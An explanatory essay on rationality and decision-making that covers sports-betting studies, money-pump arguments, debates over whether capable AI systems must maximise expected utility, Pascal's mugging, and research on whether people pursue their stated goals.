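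In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2025) found in both brokerage records and experiments that people planned to keep taking risks after gains and to stop after losses, but then took their gains early and chased their losses. More people accepted the risk in the first place if they could commit to their plan. The two experiments in the paper's 2020 draft had 940 participants.

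A rule such as "leave after the first loss" takes almost no thought to follow, so the effort of thinking can't explain why people break it. Addiction is a more extreme case. Ainslie asks why an addicted person repeatedly chooses what she often sees as the worse option, even while she is trying to stop.

### Do sports bettors know what they lose?

Sports betting has grown quickly in the United States since 2018, when the Supreme Court let states legalise it. Americans bet $121 billion on sports in 2023. In *Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?*, Brown, Grasley and Guido (2025) studied whether bettors know what this costs them. They recruited 444 frequent bettors who agreed to share their betting accounts, which let the researchers compare the bettors' expectations with their actual results.

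Participants in one study predicted how much they would win or lose for every $100 they bet over the next 30 days. On average, they expected to break even but lost 7.5 cents per dollar. Paying them for accurate predictions didn't change their answers. About 10% overestimated their returns by more than 20 cents per dollar, while 9% were too pessimistic.

When asked about past results, the bettors slightly underestimated how well they had done, so showing them their true record did not reduce their optimism. This counts against the idea that these bettors remembered their wins better than their losses. Brown and colleagues think it more likely that people interpret their record selectively, attributing losses to bad luck and wins to skill.

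People who bet heavily on parlays, which pay only if several predictions are all correct, were the most optimistic. Suppose four teams each have an even chance of winning, and a winning $1 bet on any of them returns $1.91. A $1 bet on one team loses 4.5 cents on average. A $1 parlay on all four has a 1 in 16 chance of returning $13.31, so it loses about 17 cents on average. The bookmaker's share grows with every team the bettor adds, but he sees only the larger prize. People who bet mainly on parlays overestimated their returns by 18 cents per dollar more than those who rarely bet on them. Long odds alone didn't explain the difference. The complexity of parlays may partly explain it, but parlays may also attract people who are already overoptimistic.

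The experiment also supports the entertainment account. Of the participants, 81% said betting made watching sport more fun, and 39% said they bet because they won money on average. Only 2% said they couldn't stop. *The Consequences of America's Big Bet on Sports Gambling*, published in *The Regulatory Review*, reports that households that gambled also spent more on cable television and eating out after online betting became legal, a further sign that betting is part of a night's entertainment.

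To measure self-control, Brown and colleagues offered people a bonus for betting less and asked how much cash they would take instead. People who expect to bet more than they want to should value the bonus for helping them bet less, as well as for the money. On average, people valued it at $17.58, compared with about $15.72 for someone without a self-control problem. The difference works out at only 0.7 cents per dollar bet, about a tenth of the loss they failed to expect. Few people used existing tools to limit their betting, and many who thought they had a problem set no real limit when the researchers asked them to choose one.

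The result probably understates addiction. The participants averaged 2.9 on a problem-gambling questionnaire, compared with 6.8 for weekly sports bettors in a national survey. The participants were also unusually well educated. Stanford IFDM's *The Rise of Sports Betting* (2026), a policy brief on the experiment, describes voluntary limits and reports of past losses as largely ineffective. It adds that people can now place similar bets on apps such as Kalshi, Polymarket and Robinhood.

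The losses fall most heavily on people who can least afford them. Ford School STPP (2026), a policy programme at the University of Michigan, reports that bettors with low savings, past overdrafts and more debt spend twice as large a share of their income on sports gambling as better-off bettors. The Regulatory Review describes research that found households with low savings had higher credit card balances and more overdrafts after states legalised online betting.

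### Would working out the odds help?

If a roulette player values her time at $15 an hour, a minute of arithmetic costs her 25 cents. Her expected loss exceeds that once she has bet more than $4.75 in total. So the effort of thinking can't justify staying ignorant of the odds for a whole evening, let alone for years. She doesn't need the arithmetic anyway, because most people already know the heuristic "the house always wins".

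Many gamblers know the odds. Brown and colleagues cite research finding that lottery players don't overestimate their average returns. Those who keep playing must either think the hope of winning is worth the price of a ticket or be failing to act on what they know. The account by Lieder and colleagues may explain the temptation, because a vivid jackpot may still come to mind after someone has learned that the lottery is a bad bet. But resource rationality can't easily excuse giving in, because refusing the bet takes less thought than imagining its outcomes.

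The effort of thinking is a more plausible explanation for sports betting than for roulette, because a sports bettor can't work out his chances by looking at a wheel. Suppose he makes equal bets at the odds typical of the experiment, where a winning $1 bet returned $4.60, and loses 7.5% of his stakes on average. He would need about 2,400 bets before that loss was twice its standard error. At the median rate of 17.5 bets a week, this would take more than two and a half years. A bettor who relied on his own record could therefore believe for a long time that he was breaking even. He could learn much more in a minute by looking up the share of all bets that American bookmakers kept in 2023, which was 9%, and asking why he should be an exception.

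Using a version of their model that treats all bettors as alike, Brown and colleagues estimate that a tax large enough to offset bettors' optimism and lack of self-control would cut betting by 53%. The true share of betting that depends on these mistakes is probably smaller, since the heaviest bettors were less optimistic than the rest. At least among the bettors they studied, then, roughly half of the money would still go on bets that lose on average, even if everyone knew the cost and kept to their plans.

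## Does being exploitable show that an agent ought to optimise?

Some ways of choosing are certain to lose money. Suppose a woman choosing between two laptops takes the lighter one if the difference is at least 150 grams, and otherwise takes the one with the longer battery life.

| Laptop | Weight | Battery life |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 kg | 12 hours |
| B | 1.3 kg | 11 hours |
| C | 1.2 kg | 10 hours |

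She prefers A to B and B to C because the laptops in each pair are close in weight and the first has the better battery. But she prefers C to A because C is 200 grams lighter. Suppose she owns C and will pay $1 to swap a laptop for one she prefers. A trader offers her B, then A, then C. After three swaps she has her old laptop back and is $3 poorer, and the trader can start again.

Philosophers call such a series of offers a money pump. An agent is exploitable if there is a series of offers that it would accept one by one and that would leave it worse off. The woman's rule is an ordinary heuristic that would serve her well enough in a shop, so the money pump looks like a reason to distrust heuristics in general. If she instead gave each laptop a utility and traded only for a higher one, the trader couldn't exploit her this way, because she would never trade back to the laptop she started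 with.

### From three swaps to expected utility

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent chooses as if she were maximising expected utility exactly when her preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two options, she prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
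- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble with B in place of A.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, then she prefers B to some gambles between A and C, but prefers others to B.

The laptop owner's preferences violate transitivity. The theorem gives her no reason to change them, so philosophers use money pumps to supply one. They argue that she ought to meet a condition if breaking it exposes her to a sure loss. In 2022, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book with a money-pump argument for each of the four conditions.

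Some writers on artificial intelligence use the same reasoning to predict that AI systems will come to act as if they maximised expected utility. They argue that an agent whose choices don't fit expected utility is somewhere throwing away things it wants. They expect developers to work hard to make their systems capable, and they think capable systems won't throw things away. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an Arbital essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a popular statement of this argument.

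The philosopher Adam Bales divides this argument into three premises: that an agent is exploitable if it violates any of the four conditions, that highly capable AI won't be exploitable, and that knowing a system maximises expected utility helps us predict what it will do. He rejects all three, and most of his reasons apply to people as well.

### Conditions without a money pump

Bales objects to the first premise on the grounds that nobody has found a money pump for continuity. A man might value a holiday at $1,000 more than staying at home, but prefer staying at home to accepting any risk of death, however small. He would pay $900 to remove a 10% risk of dying on the holiday, and the same to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. This is a strange way to spend money, but he gets something for it, so it isn't a guaranteed loss. Bales suggests treating continuity as a simplifying assumption or doing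 without it, since some mathematical theories of choice don't need it.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, disputes the case for completeness. Suppose a woman owns a valuable painting and could swap it for her grandmother's lost letters. She prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to one option would make her prefer it. If she still prefers neither, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

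A trader might try to exploit the gap by offering her the letters for the painting, and then the painting with a scratched frame for the letters. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but if she accepts both, she ends up with a worse version of what she had. Thornley replies that she can follow a rule of never taking anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Having given up the painting, she then refuses the one with the scratched frame. This rule never requires her to act against a preference, provided that she knows which offers are coming, can think ahead, and has transitive strict preferences, meaning that if she prefers one thing to a second and the second to a third, she also prefers the first to the third. She can therefore avoid being exploited by the trader even though no utility function fits her preferences.

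Thornley also examined the theorems cited for the link between exploitation and maximising, and found that none of them establishes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and a later one by Savage are about which preferences fit expected utility, and neither involves exploitation. Dutch book arguments, which involve sets of bets that lose money whatever happens, restrict how confident an agent can be in various claims but not what she prefers. A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none. The complete class theorem does connect maximising with avoiding dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three conditions also assume completeness, so Thornley thinks they fail along with the case for completeness. Bales objects to only one of the three, the money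 pump for continuity.

Even someone with complete preferences over outcomes can avoid dominated strategies without maximising. *Let's look for coherence theorems* (2023) proves this with a game. A referee secretly picks a whole number, and the player can either decline to play or name a number. She dies if she names the secret number and gets a cookie if she names any other. Declining isn't dominated, because any number she names might be the fatal one.

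But no expected-utility maximiser would decline. The probabilities of infinitely many numbers add up to 1, so some numbers must be as improbable as she likes. If dying is a million times as bad as the cookie is good, she needs a number with less than about a one-in-a-million chance of being the secret one. The proof depends on there being infinitely many numbers. If there were only ten, each equally likely, declining would maximise her expected utility if she thought dying at least nine times as bad as the cookie was good.

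One reader objected that someone who turns down every good bet because she might lose is still doing something wrong, even if her choices aren't dominated. That seems right, but we can't say which bets are good without probabilities and utilities, which the argument was supposed to show she must have.

### What the defenders say

Another reader answered Thornley with a short theorem of his own. Let $a$ be the most the laptop owner would pay to swap C for B, $b$ the most she would pay to swap B for A, and $c$ the most she would pay to swap A for C. A trader who takes her round the circle gains $a+b+c$, so to be safe she needs

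$$a+b+c \le 0, \quad\text{and therefore}\quad c \le -(a+b)$$

If she would pay $1 for each of the first two swaps, she must demand at least $2 to go back from A to C. Thornley accepts the theorem but points out that it rules out only cycles. The theorem also assumes that she has a price for every swap, and someone with a preferential gap may not have one.

A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* replies that if an agent has no preference between two things, a trader can swap them in whichever direction suits the trader, because the agent has no reason to object. The agent does have a reason if it remembers what it gave up, which is why Thornley's rule works. The commenter adds that an agent can lose by passing up free money as well as by paying money out.

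John Wentworth and David Lorell develop that second point in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). Four years earlier, Wentworth had described agents with incomplete preferences who trade only when they prefer what is on offer. An owner who followed this rule would keep the painting, so the trick with the scratched frame would fail. But if the trader would later give her the painting plus $100 for the letters, she misses out on the $100 by refusing to swap the painting for the letters now. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that she would do better, even by her original preferences, to commit to more complete preferences, and that capable agents will tend to do so.

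Thornley replies in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?* that it considers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences. The owner could instead compare whole plans, drop any plan that ends with something she likes less than the result of another, and stick to one of the rest. In the $100 example, she drops the plan of just keeping the painting and chooses between the letters and the painting plus $100. In the example where the painting comes back scratched, she drops the plan that ends with the scratched painting. She doesn't have to rank the painting against the letters in either case.

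This looks like a sound defence of incomplete preferences, but it is demanding, because the agent has to foresee the offers and remember her plan. Thornley has become less sure that we should assume advanced AI systems will know their offers in advance. His rule about rejected options also goes wrong when circumstances change. Suppose a home-seller turns down $200,000, and then the market falls and the best she can hope for is $190,000. The original rule would require her to refuse it. After a reader raised this kind of problem, Thornley limited the rule to cases where the agent has learned nothing new since she turned the option down.

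### The price of perfect consistency

Bales also disputes the claim that capable agents will get rid of whatever makes them exploitable. Company boards survive in competitive markets, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences even if each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Boards keep voting, presumably because nobody exploits the cycle or because voting has other advantages.

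Consistent preferences are less useful than they first seem. To run a money pump, a trader has to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and have the right goods to trade. Most people who want someone else's money have easier methods. The victims of Wincapita lost their savings because they believed false information, and transitive preferences wouldn't have protected them.

Checking preferences for cycles also takes a long time. With 1,000 options there are 499,500 pairs, so an agent who spent ten seconds comparing each pair would need nearly 1,400 hours before she could start looking for cycles. She could avoid cycles by giving every option a score, but working out the scores is the calculation that her heuristics let her skip. Bales notes that some researchers think the problem also affects agents who only act *as if* they maximised expected utility, since they too must somehow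 have found the answers. He thinks a rough approximation may still be feasible.

Removing a cycle also means giving up a preference. If the laptop owner stops preferring C to A, she may later pay to swap C for A, which would make her worse off by her old preferences.

A limited agent has a simpler defence. Suppose the laptop owner would need an hour, worth $15 to her, to find and fix the flaw in her rule. She could instead refuse to make more than three swaps with any one trader, so that each could take at most $3 from her. The limit costs her less than the repair if she expects to meet fewer than five such traders. Without either, a trader who made one swap a minute could take $480 from her in an eight-hour day.

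If several traders work together, each can take his $3, so she might prefer a rule about the goods: never pay to get back something she has paid to give up. This stops the pump after two swaps, however many traders there are. It also covers losses that involve no trader, such as circling a room because each seat looks better than the last. But she has to remember what she has owned, and she sometimes can't undo a real mistake.

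A money pump is good evidence of a particular flaw, but whether the flaw is worth fixing depends on how much the agent is likely to lose because of it. Bales similarly thinks the danger of exploitation may push AI systems closer to maximising expected utility, mostly in situations they often meet and where someone might exploit them. Some of Thornley's critics say that most defenders of the money-pump argument only ever meant roughly this.

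### Maximising what?

Bales's third objection is that the conclusion is empty without some limit on what the utilities can be about. Anyone's behaviour maximises expected utility if we give a high utility to whatever she does and zero to everything else. Even the laptop owner could be maximising expected utility, if she values having B at ten o'clock, A at five past and C at ten past enough to pay $3 for the sequence.

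This affects advice as much as prediction, because an instruction that every possible action satisfies can't guide anyone. We can call the laptop owner's swaps a mistake only if we already know that she cares about laptops and money, not the order in which she owns things. Bales thinks researchers could find plausible limits on what AI systems want, for instance by studying how developers train them. But he suspects we would then learn more from knowing what a system is likely to want than from knowing that it maximises.

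### How to rob a maximiser

An agent who maximises expected utility is safe from the laptop trader, but a stranger may be able to take her money without trading anything. He asks her for $5 and promises in return a benefit worth $10^{12}$ dollars. She thinks he is almost certainly lying and gives him one chance in $10^9$ of telling the truth. The expected value of his promise is then

$$10^{-9} \times \$10^{12} = \$1{,}000$$

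If she values benefits in proportion to their size, she hands over the $5. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of heaven makes religious belief a good bet. She has made a good deal by her own probabilities, so this isn't strictly a money pump. But if 200 strangers try it, she will have paid $1,000 for about a one in five million chance of getting anything in return.

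She might reply that a promise that large deserves an even lower probability, say one in $10^{12}$. His offer is then worth only $1 and she refuses, so he promises a thousand times as much. To be safe from every promise, she needs the probability $p(x)$ that he will deliver a benefit of $x$ dollars to satisfy

$$p(x) < \frac{5}{x}$$

for every $x$. Bigger promises do more often come from liars, so perhaps the probability falls that fast, but it is hard to see what experience could tell her so. She can also ask, as Bales suggests for a similar case, whether this stranger is really the best use of her money if she is hoping for an enormous benefit. He probably isn't. But that only sends her money to some other long shot.

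Many people would instead put a ceiling on utility. If nothing can be worth more to her than $1 million is, one chance in $10^9$ is worth at most a tenth of a cent, and the stranger gets nothing. The cost is that very large differences stop mattering. Suppose a rescuer's utility for saving $x$ lives is

$$u(x) = \frac{10{,}000\,x}{x+10{,}000}$$

which never reaches 10,000. Saving a million people is worth about 9,901 to her, and saving a billion is worth about 9,999.9. She would therefore save a million people for certain rather than take a 99% chance of saving a billion, since 0.99 × 9,999.9 is just under 9,900. A higher ceiling would change that choice, but it would also make it easier for strangers to get money out of her.

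She could instead treat very small probabilities as zero. If she ignores anything below one in a million, she refuses the stranger, but now someone else can exploit her. Suppose an insurance company pays her $1 to take on a one-in-two-million risk of losing $10 million. She ignores the risk and accepts, although it costs her $5 on average. After 1,000 such contracts, she has earned $1,000 and has about a one-in-2,000 chance of ruin, an average loss of $5,000. She could protect herself by judging the contracts together, but only if she knew the others were coming.

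The usual rule against fraud, never to pay for a promise you can't check, deals with the stranger with almost no effort, but an agent who follows it will miss a genuine benefactor if one ever turns up. If she trusts her estimate of one in $10^9$, she has to conclude that the rule isn't worth following, though others may trust the rule more than the estimate.

### Judging methods by their promises

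Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, propose judging an agent's rationality by her record instead of the consistency of her preferences. They start from a difficulty Savage noticed with bets on remote digits of pi. Suppose one option pays 1 if a remote binary digit of pi is 1 and nothing if it is 0, and another pays 0.6 for certain. Standard theory requires the agent to know the digit, but a sensible person who can't compute it takes the 0.6.

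The agent faces an endless series of decisions, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and has a list of methods to consider. In each decision, a method recommends an option with a promised reward. The agent also makes her own estimate of the reward she will get.

First, she must not be too optimistic in the long run. If $e_t$ is her estimate in decision $t$ and $r_t$ is her reward, then as the number of decisions $T$ grows, any positive value of this average must shrink to nothing:

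$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t - r_t)$$

Second, if a method keeps predicting a higher reward than she estimates, she must keep testing it by doing what it recommends. She can go on rejecting it only if its total reward over these tests falls further and further below the total it predicted, so that the sum of $r_t - h_t$ decreases without limit, where $r_t$ is the reward she receives and $h_t$ is the reward the method predicted.

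Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. The agent gives every method a budget and tops it up with a small allowance. Each method bids its promised reward or its whole budget, whichever is smaller. The agent follows the method with the highest bid, then subtracts the bid from that method's budget and adds the reward she receives.

Suppose method X always promises 1 and delivers 0.5, while method Y promises 0.6 and delivers it. Under one of the paper's allowance schemes, X receives $1/n$ in round $n$, or about 14.4 over a million rounds, and Y receives a quarter of that. Within a few rounds, Y has enough to bid 0.6. From then on, X has to bid at least 0.6 to win and gets only 0.5 back, so it loses at least 0.1 each time it wins. If these are the only two methods, the agent will follow X fewer than 200 times in a million rounds.

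Such an agent is safe from money pumps in the long run. Suppose that in each decision, a quick method can identify an option that guarantees a minimum reward, and the size of that minimum. Her average reward will eventually be at least the average of those minimums. She also learns to value a gamble at its expected reward, even a gamble on digits of pi that none of her methods can predict. Where maximising expected reward is feasible, she comes to do it because it works, without having to assume at the start that she should.

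The standard also limits how much the stranger who promises an enormous reward can take from the agent. No reward can exceed 1, which caps his promise, and a method that recommends paying him loses credit each time he fails to deliver. The agent never entirely stops testing that method, but the tests become so rare that her average loss from them shrinks towards zero.

All these guarantees hold only in the limit. An agent could lose money in each of her first million decisions and still meet the standard, as long as she did well enough afterwards. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could tell an agent how best to spend ten hours of computing, for example, on any problem she might face. She also needs somewhat more computing time than the methods she judges. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if her list contains every method that runs within a certain time limit, she can't in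 general keep to that limit herself.

In the theory, the value of a choice also depends only on its immediate reward, not on its effect on later decisions. That is a serious gap if a single test can be ruinous, as when the method being tested recommends betting the house. The theory's agent can recover from testing bad methods because she has endless decisions ahead of her, but the retirement saver has only about 40.

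## Do people pursue the goals they state?

In the examples, we assumed that the phone buyer wanted a cheap plan and the saver wanted a good pension. With real people, we usually have to rely on what they say they want, and they often do things that hardly serve those goals.

*Humans are not automatically strategic* (Salamon, 2010) discusses a man whose only goal is to become a great comedian and make a living from it. To improve, he decides to watch re-runs of an old cartoon, *Garfield and Friends*. Salamon took this example from another writer on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, who admitted it was a little silly. Her own examples are more familiar. Many people go through long training "to make money" without first spending a few hours comparing salaries. Others type for hours every day with two fingers and never try a typing course.

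Salamon accepts that people have goals in a limited sense. They tell themselves and others about their goals, look for activities that seem to fit, and sometimes feel glad or disappointed about the results. But they don't automatically ask what they are trying to achieve, or how they could tell whether they had achieved it. They aren't automatically curious about information that would help, and they don't gather it. They rarely test several methods and then put most of their effort into the ones that work best. They also don't check that they really want the goal, or choose surroundings and company that will keep them motivated.

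Salamon's explanation starts with an eight-year-old who fails a calculus test. Most possible answers are wrong and nothing guides him to the right ones, so we don't need a fear of success to explain his failure. Similarly, most of the things a person could do to become a comedian don't work, and neither evolution nor culture has pushed people firmly towards the few that do. Understanding this isn't enough to change our behaviour, because abstract reasoning has only limited control over what we feel like doing. For example, Salamon knows that she is safe on the glass floor of a tall building, but this doesn't automatically change how she behaves there.

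This is a guess supported by examples. Salamon also estimates that perhaps 5% of people could see why the missing steps would help if someone pointed them out, but she gives no evidence for the figure.

### Is an hour of comparing salaries too expensive?

The cost of thinking can't easily explain why people don't compare salaries. Suppose a woman is choosing between two training courses purely for the money, and one leads to jobs that pay $3,000 a year more, or $90,000 over a 30-year career. Her time is worth $15 an hour, so an hour spent comparing salaries is worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 6,000 chance of moving her to the better-paid course.

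Checking could be worthwhile even if she didn't know in advance, as we do, what to check. If she had 200 possible checks and no idea which one mattered, doing them all would cost her $3,000, which would be worth it if it had more than a 1 in 30 chance of moving her to the better course. And someone training for the money shouldn't need to go through 200 ideas before she thinks of looking up the pay.

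The time needed to practise is a better excuse for the two-finger typist. Suppose she types 3,000 words a day at 30 words a minute, and 20 hours of practice would raise her speed to 50. She would save 40 minutes a day and recover the practice time in 30 days. But if she composes as she types, her thinking may slow her down more than her fingers do, and she may never recover the practice time.

The salary comparison probably doesn't occur to many people. Skipping it saves them an hour, but they never decided that the hour was better spent elsewhere. This would also explain why high stakes don't always help, since a person can't give more attention to a question she hasn't thought of.

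### Borrowing other people's judgement

One reader replied to Salamon that people leave much of their reasoning to those around them because it takes less effort. Students, for example, take degrees that others respect, and use that respect as an easy way to judge what a degree is worth. The reader would also trust an enthusiastic friend who has made 20 bungee jumps more than an argument about how the equipment works.

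Twenty safe jumps are weak evidence, though. If one jump in eight were fatal, a jumper would survive 20 in a row about 7% of the time. The company has had thousands of customers and is still open, which is more reassuring.

Someone in the same discussion replied that the reader was half right. They argued that social signs are better than nothing, but salaries and useful skills now change faster than the advice people pass on, so a little research can often improve on that advice.

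A more radical view is that planning itself is a set of habits that people learn from each other. A girl near the end of school starts looking at colleges because that is what people do at her age, not because she has worked backwards from what she wants in life. Her behaviour still looks purposeful because people copy the habits of those who succeed, which over many generations favours habits that achieve something. On this view, people train for years without comparing salaries because the custom they learned includes enrolling on a course but not looking up the pay.

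The evidence that long-term planning is a learned habit is mostly introspection. People can also plan in games they have never seen before, such as the farm game, with no custom to follow. But this doesn't refute the view, because many of the farm players seemed to plan only one step ahead. A better test would compare places where people openly discuss their pay with places where they don't. If long-term planning is a learned habit, students of equal ability should look up salaries much more often where people discuss them.

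### Four readings of the gap

A gap between what someone says he wants and what he does has at least four possible explanations. The table applies them to the comedian.

| Reading | What is going on | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| He doesn't mean it | He likes being known as a future comedian | He turns down an easy, free chance to perform |
| Other goals compete | He wants to succeed, but he also wants relaxing evenings | He takes more effective steps once they become more pleasant |
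| His rule is a reasonable economy | "Do something connected with comedy" works fairly well for little effort | Better methods gain him less than they cost, and he uses them when they become cheaper |
| His rule is a mistake | The rule works badly, and a better one would cost him little | He changes his method when someone explains this, and wishes he had known sooner |

In a 2026 reply to Salamon, chrislakin guesses that people are "actually optimizing for other things". Some say they want to learn Chinese and then download Duolingo, a language app. Others say they want to get fit but do only what is fun and sociable.

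This may be true of many people, but almost any activity serves some goal, so the guess needs independent evidence. Salamon also claims that people are no better at pursuing their other goals. For example, she says they spend their Saturdays "enjoying themselves" without tracking which activities they enjoy. If she is right, a hidden wish for fun can't fully explain why someone works so ineffectively towards fitness, because he isn't pursuing fun effectively either.

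An experiment could separate some of these explanations. Suppose 100 people about to start courses say they chose them for the money, and a researcher gives a random half of them a list of salaries for different courses. If many more people in that half than in the other switch to courses that lead to better-paid jobs, those who switched had probably been making a mistake. If hardly anyone switches, they may not have meant what they said, may have had another goal such as staying near their families, or may already have chosen well. The researcher could then offer to pay for visits home and see whether the people who wanted to stay near their families change their minds.

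Information won't correct every mistake. Another reader of Salamon's essay distinguished three ways in which the comedian might go wrong:

- He thinks about his options and picks a bad one.
- He never stops to think, like a digger wasp that keeps repeating its routine when someone disturbs it.
- He knows that he should perform at an open-mike night but is too frightened, so he watches cartoons because it feels like progress.

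Better information helps only in the first case. If he never stops to think, he needs a prompt, and *practical everyday human strategizing* (2022) suggests lists of questions to answer in writing. If he is frightened, he needs a less frightening way to start. His goal may also change from one moment to the next, as it does for a gambler who plans to leave after the first loss and then stays.

### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

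Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that watching people can't reveal what they want unless we assume something about how they plan. For example, these two explanations of the comedian predict exactly the same behaviour:

- He wants to be a comedian and is bad at choosing how.
- He wants to watch cartoons and is good at choosing how.

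Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with two parts. The reward function $R$ gives a value to each action in each situation, and the planner $p$ turns those values into behaviour. If $\pi$ is the full list of what the person would do in every situation, then

$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer can see only the behaviour, $\pi$. Any reward function $R$ is compatible with it, because there is always a planner that ignores $R$ and outputs $\pi$. So even an observer who knew what the comedian would do in every possible situation couldn't rule out any account of what he wants.

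Scientists often choose between theories that fit the evidence equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. By this measure, three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- He wants nothing, and his planner makes him do what he does anyway.
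- At every moment, he wants to do exactly what he is doing.
- At every moment, he wants to avoid exactly what he is doing, and his planner always picks the worst option.

Each of these adds only a line or two to a description of his behaviour. An explanation that fits his behaviour can't be much shorter than that description, because running the explanation reproduces the behaviour.

We can't even tell whether someone wants a thing or wants to avoid it by choosing the simplest explanation of their behaviour. Suppose the comedian watches cartoons instead of performing, and that cartoons are worth 0 to him. Performing might be worth 1 to him if he always picks the worse option, or −1 if he always picks the better one. The two explanations are about equally simple.

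The explanation most people would find sensible is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which of a person's actions are mistakes and how serious they are. For instance, it would have to account for why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but don't prove it. Their result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character.

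People nevertheless often agree about each other's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. The evidence in the table of four readings also depends on such assumptions. For example, we assume that a man who regrets his method wanted the goal, but his regret is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to it too.

Looking at how someone reaches a decision can help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a full house, a hand that only four tens can beat. Only one of the 990 pairs of cards that Bob could be holding gives him four tens, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, matching his bet so that they compare hands. She may want his money and think, going by the cards, that she will win. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting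 him win, and think, going by his confidence, that he has the better hand.

If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose, as long as we knew that the part labelled "chance of winning" really estimates that chance. This would be harder with a human brain, which has no labelled parts.

Resource rationality could supply one of the missing assumptions, namely that people use the best strategies their brains can run. Armstrong and Mindermann think this approach would be extremely difficult in practice. It would also require people's goals to be roughly the same as evolution's, which Armstrong and Mindermann are sure is false.

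### Acting for reasons without optimising

In everyday life, we assume that people generally act for the reasons they have. A woman reaches into a jar because she wants a cookie and believes there is one inside. *In Defence of Individual Rationality* (Borg, 2022) argues that experiments on biases haven't refuted this assumption. Borg thinks critics set the standard too high by requiring people to maximise utility, consider all the evidence, and follow logic and probability theory. She would count people as rational if they aim for a good enough result, look at some of the evidence, and reason in a way that suits the problem. For example, a man who has decided to buy a Honda and skips the Toyota adverts is ignoring evidence, but he saves his attention for other decisions.

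Borg also thinks that people in experiments often understand a question differently from the researcher. For example, they are more willing to have an operation with "an 80% chance of survival" than one with "a 20% chance of death". This may be sensible, because a speaker who mentions survival seems to be offering hope, while one who mentions death seems to be warning them.

She says something similar about the bat-and-ball problem. If "the bat costs $1 more" means that a buyer pays another dollar for the bat after buying the ball, the ball does cost 10 cents. This interpretation is harder to accept, because people who answer 10 cents seem to half notice a mistake.

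By Borg's standard, the comedian acts for a reason if he believes that cartoons will make him funnier. Salamon could agree and still say that the comedian should have looked for better reasons. Borg and Salamon might disagree about the woman who trains for the money without looking up the pay. Borg allows her to ignore some evidence only if her way of reasoning suits the problem, and ignoring salaries doesn't seem to suit choosing a career for its salary. Borg accepts that people sometimes act against their better judgement, as the frightened comedian does, but she treats such cases as exceptions.

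### Does looking for the best job pay?

If people often pursue their goals badly, they might do better by trying harder to find the best option. In *Doing Better but Feeling Worse*, Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz (2006) followed students from 11 American colleges and universities as they looked for jobs in their final year. In November 2001, 548 students rated 11 statements about themselves on a scale from 1 to 9, including one about checking other radio stations even when fairly satisfied with the current one. The researchers called high scorers maximisers and low scorers satisficers. They surveyed the students again in February, when 69.5% responded, and in May, when 56% did.

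| | Maximisers | Satisficers |
|---|---|---|
| Average starting salary | $44,515 | $37,085 |
| Satisfaction with the accepted job, out of 9 | 7.02 | 7.58 |
| Negative feelings about the search in November, out of 9 | 5.54 | 4.81 |

The maximisers' average salary was 20% higher, before adjusting for other differences between the groups. Maximisers were more likely to be men and to attend top-ranked universities, both of which tended to go with higher pay. After adjusting for these differences and for students' grades, ages and subjects, Iyengar and colleagues found that each extra point on the scale went with $2,630 more in salary. If scores were roughly normally distributed, that implies a gap of about $4,500, or 12%, between the higher- and lower-scoring halves.

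The salary analysis covered only about 125 students, because many had dropped out of the study or hadn't yet accepted a job. Nobody assigned students to search in a particular way, so maximisers may also have differed in ambition or in how much they cared about money. Maximisers didn't get significantly more interviews or offers, but they relied more on rankings, career services, family and comparisons with other students, which accounted for part of the salary difference.

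Maximisers were less satisfied even when Iyengar and colleagues compared people with similar salaries. They more often daydreamed about jobs they weren't pursuing and wished they had explored more options, which accounted for most of the difference in satisfaction. They also felt worse at the start of the search, but adjusting for this gave similar results. The last survey came before most of the students could have started their new jobs, so it measured how they felt about an offer rather than the work itself.

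Whether the maximisers did better depends on their goals. A wider search seems to have helped students who wanted a high salary, but it may not have helped those who wanted to feel content with their choice. The study also doesn't test optimising, because no student could examine every available job; at most, it compares people who search more with people who search less.

Psychologists disagree about whether the questionnaire measures even that. Barry Schwartz and others published it in 2002, and later researchers found that it mixes three things: having high standards, searching through many alternatives, and finding decisions difficult. Someone could agree with one of its statements, "When shopping, I have a hard time finding clothes that I really love", because she is fussy, indecisive or hard to fit. The 11 answers were also only loosely consistent with each other. Their reliability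 was 0.6 out of a perfect 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.7.

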